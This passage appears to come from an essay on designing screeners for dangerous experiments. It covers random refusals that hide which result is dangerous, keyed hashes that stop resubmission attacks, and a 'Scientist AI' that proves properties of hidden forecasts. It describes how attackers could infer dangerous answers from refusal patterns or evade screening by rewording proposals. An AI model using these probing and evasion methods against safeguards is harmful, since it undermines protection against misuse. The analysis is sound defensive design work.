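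People can also learn from a refusal. If an always-correct screener blocks only additive 3, anyone who knows the rule can tell from a "block" that additive 3 is the one that works. The screener can make a "block" less informative by also blocking some harmless experiments at random. If it blocks a quarter of them, the probability of a "block" is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/4, or 11/32. Additive 3 accounts for 4/32 of that, so after a "block" there is a 4/11 chance, or about 36%, that additive 3 is the one that works. About 22% of all proposals would then be harmless experiments blocked at random.

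If the screener blocks a fraction f of the harmless experiments, the chance that a blocked experiment involves additive 3 is 1/(1 + 7f).

| Harmless experiments blocked | Chance that a "block" means additive 3 | Bits revealed about additive 3 | Average trials left for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 36% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 43% | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| All | 12.5% | 0 | 4.5 |

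The first harmless experiments that the screener blocks provide the most protection. Blocking 10% of them lowers the chance from 100% to 59%, but lowering it to 25% requires blocking more than 40%.

When dangerous results are rare, randomly blocking a smaller share of harmless experiments can obscure what a "block" means. If only one of 1,024 additives is dangerous, blocking 1% of the harmless experiments leaves a 9% chance that an additive that gets a "block" is the dangerous one. An attacker would still find that useful, because the chance was about 0.1% before the "block".

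This protection fails if an applicant can resubmit a proposal and get a new random decision. A dangerous experiment would be blocked every time and a harmless one would soon get through, so repeated blocks would suggest that the experiment is dangerous. With the screener that blocks a quarter of harmless experiments, five blocks in a row would mean a 99% chance that additive 3 was the one that works.

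The screener therefore has to give the same answer to the same proposal every time. It could do this without keeping a copy by basing the random decision on a keyed hash of the proposal, much as SecureDNA uses keyed hashes to find matches. But an applicant could get a new hash by changing a few words, just as the contest participants got new test inputs by changing irrelevant details. So the hash should cover only what matters, such as the candidates and the property under test.

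Random refusals would also be hard to defend to a laboratory that has lost a year's work. Rating experiments by broad class similarly hides the dangerous case among harmless ones, but the screener can explain the rule. When an AI model refuses every medical question, users learn almost nothing from a refusal about which questions are dangerous. But refusing them all blocks far more useful work than the eight-additive screener would.

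If a Scientist AI returns "noprediction" only when releasing an answer would add too much risk, a user can compile a list of dangerous questions by noting which ones get that symbol. Its designers could make it return the symbol for some harmless questions too, but they would have to decide how much useful science to give up.

### Someone still has to know

All these procedures hide a finding from one party, but they require another party to possess it already. An expert has to recognise a threat before adding it to SecureDNA's list. Google's researchers had the circuits before they proved anything about them, and the AI companies had their discoveries before the agencies issued a warning. These methods would help a screener judge an experiment that nobody has run only if a person or an AI system had first predicted the result.

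An AI system could be the first party. Before a laboratory tested the eight additives, a Scientist AI could calculate the probability that each would work. It could then publish a hash of this forecast combined with a long random number, so that nobody could work out the forecast by guessing. Next, it could prove that the hidden forecast and a published harm function gave an expected harm below 20. A committee could then approve the experiment without learning which additive the system rated most likely to work.

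Such a proof would show only that the system had done the arithmetic correctly. Google's claim suited a zero-knowledge proof because a computer can check whether a point addition is right. No program can check in advance whether additive 3 has a 65% chance of working, or whether 100 is a reasonable figure for the harm. The committee would have to trust the forecast based on the system's record on other experiments.

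The system would also still possess the forecast, even inside sealed hardware, because anyone who stole the model could make the same prediction again.
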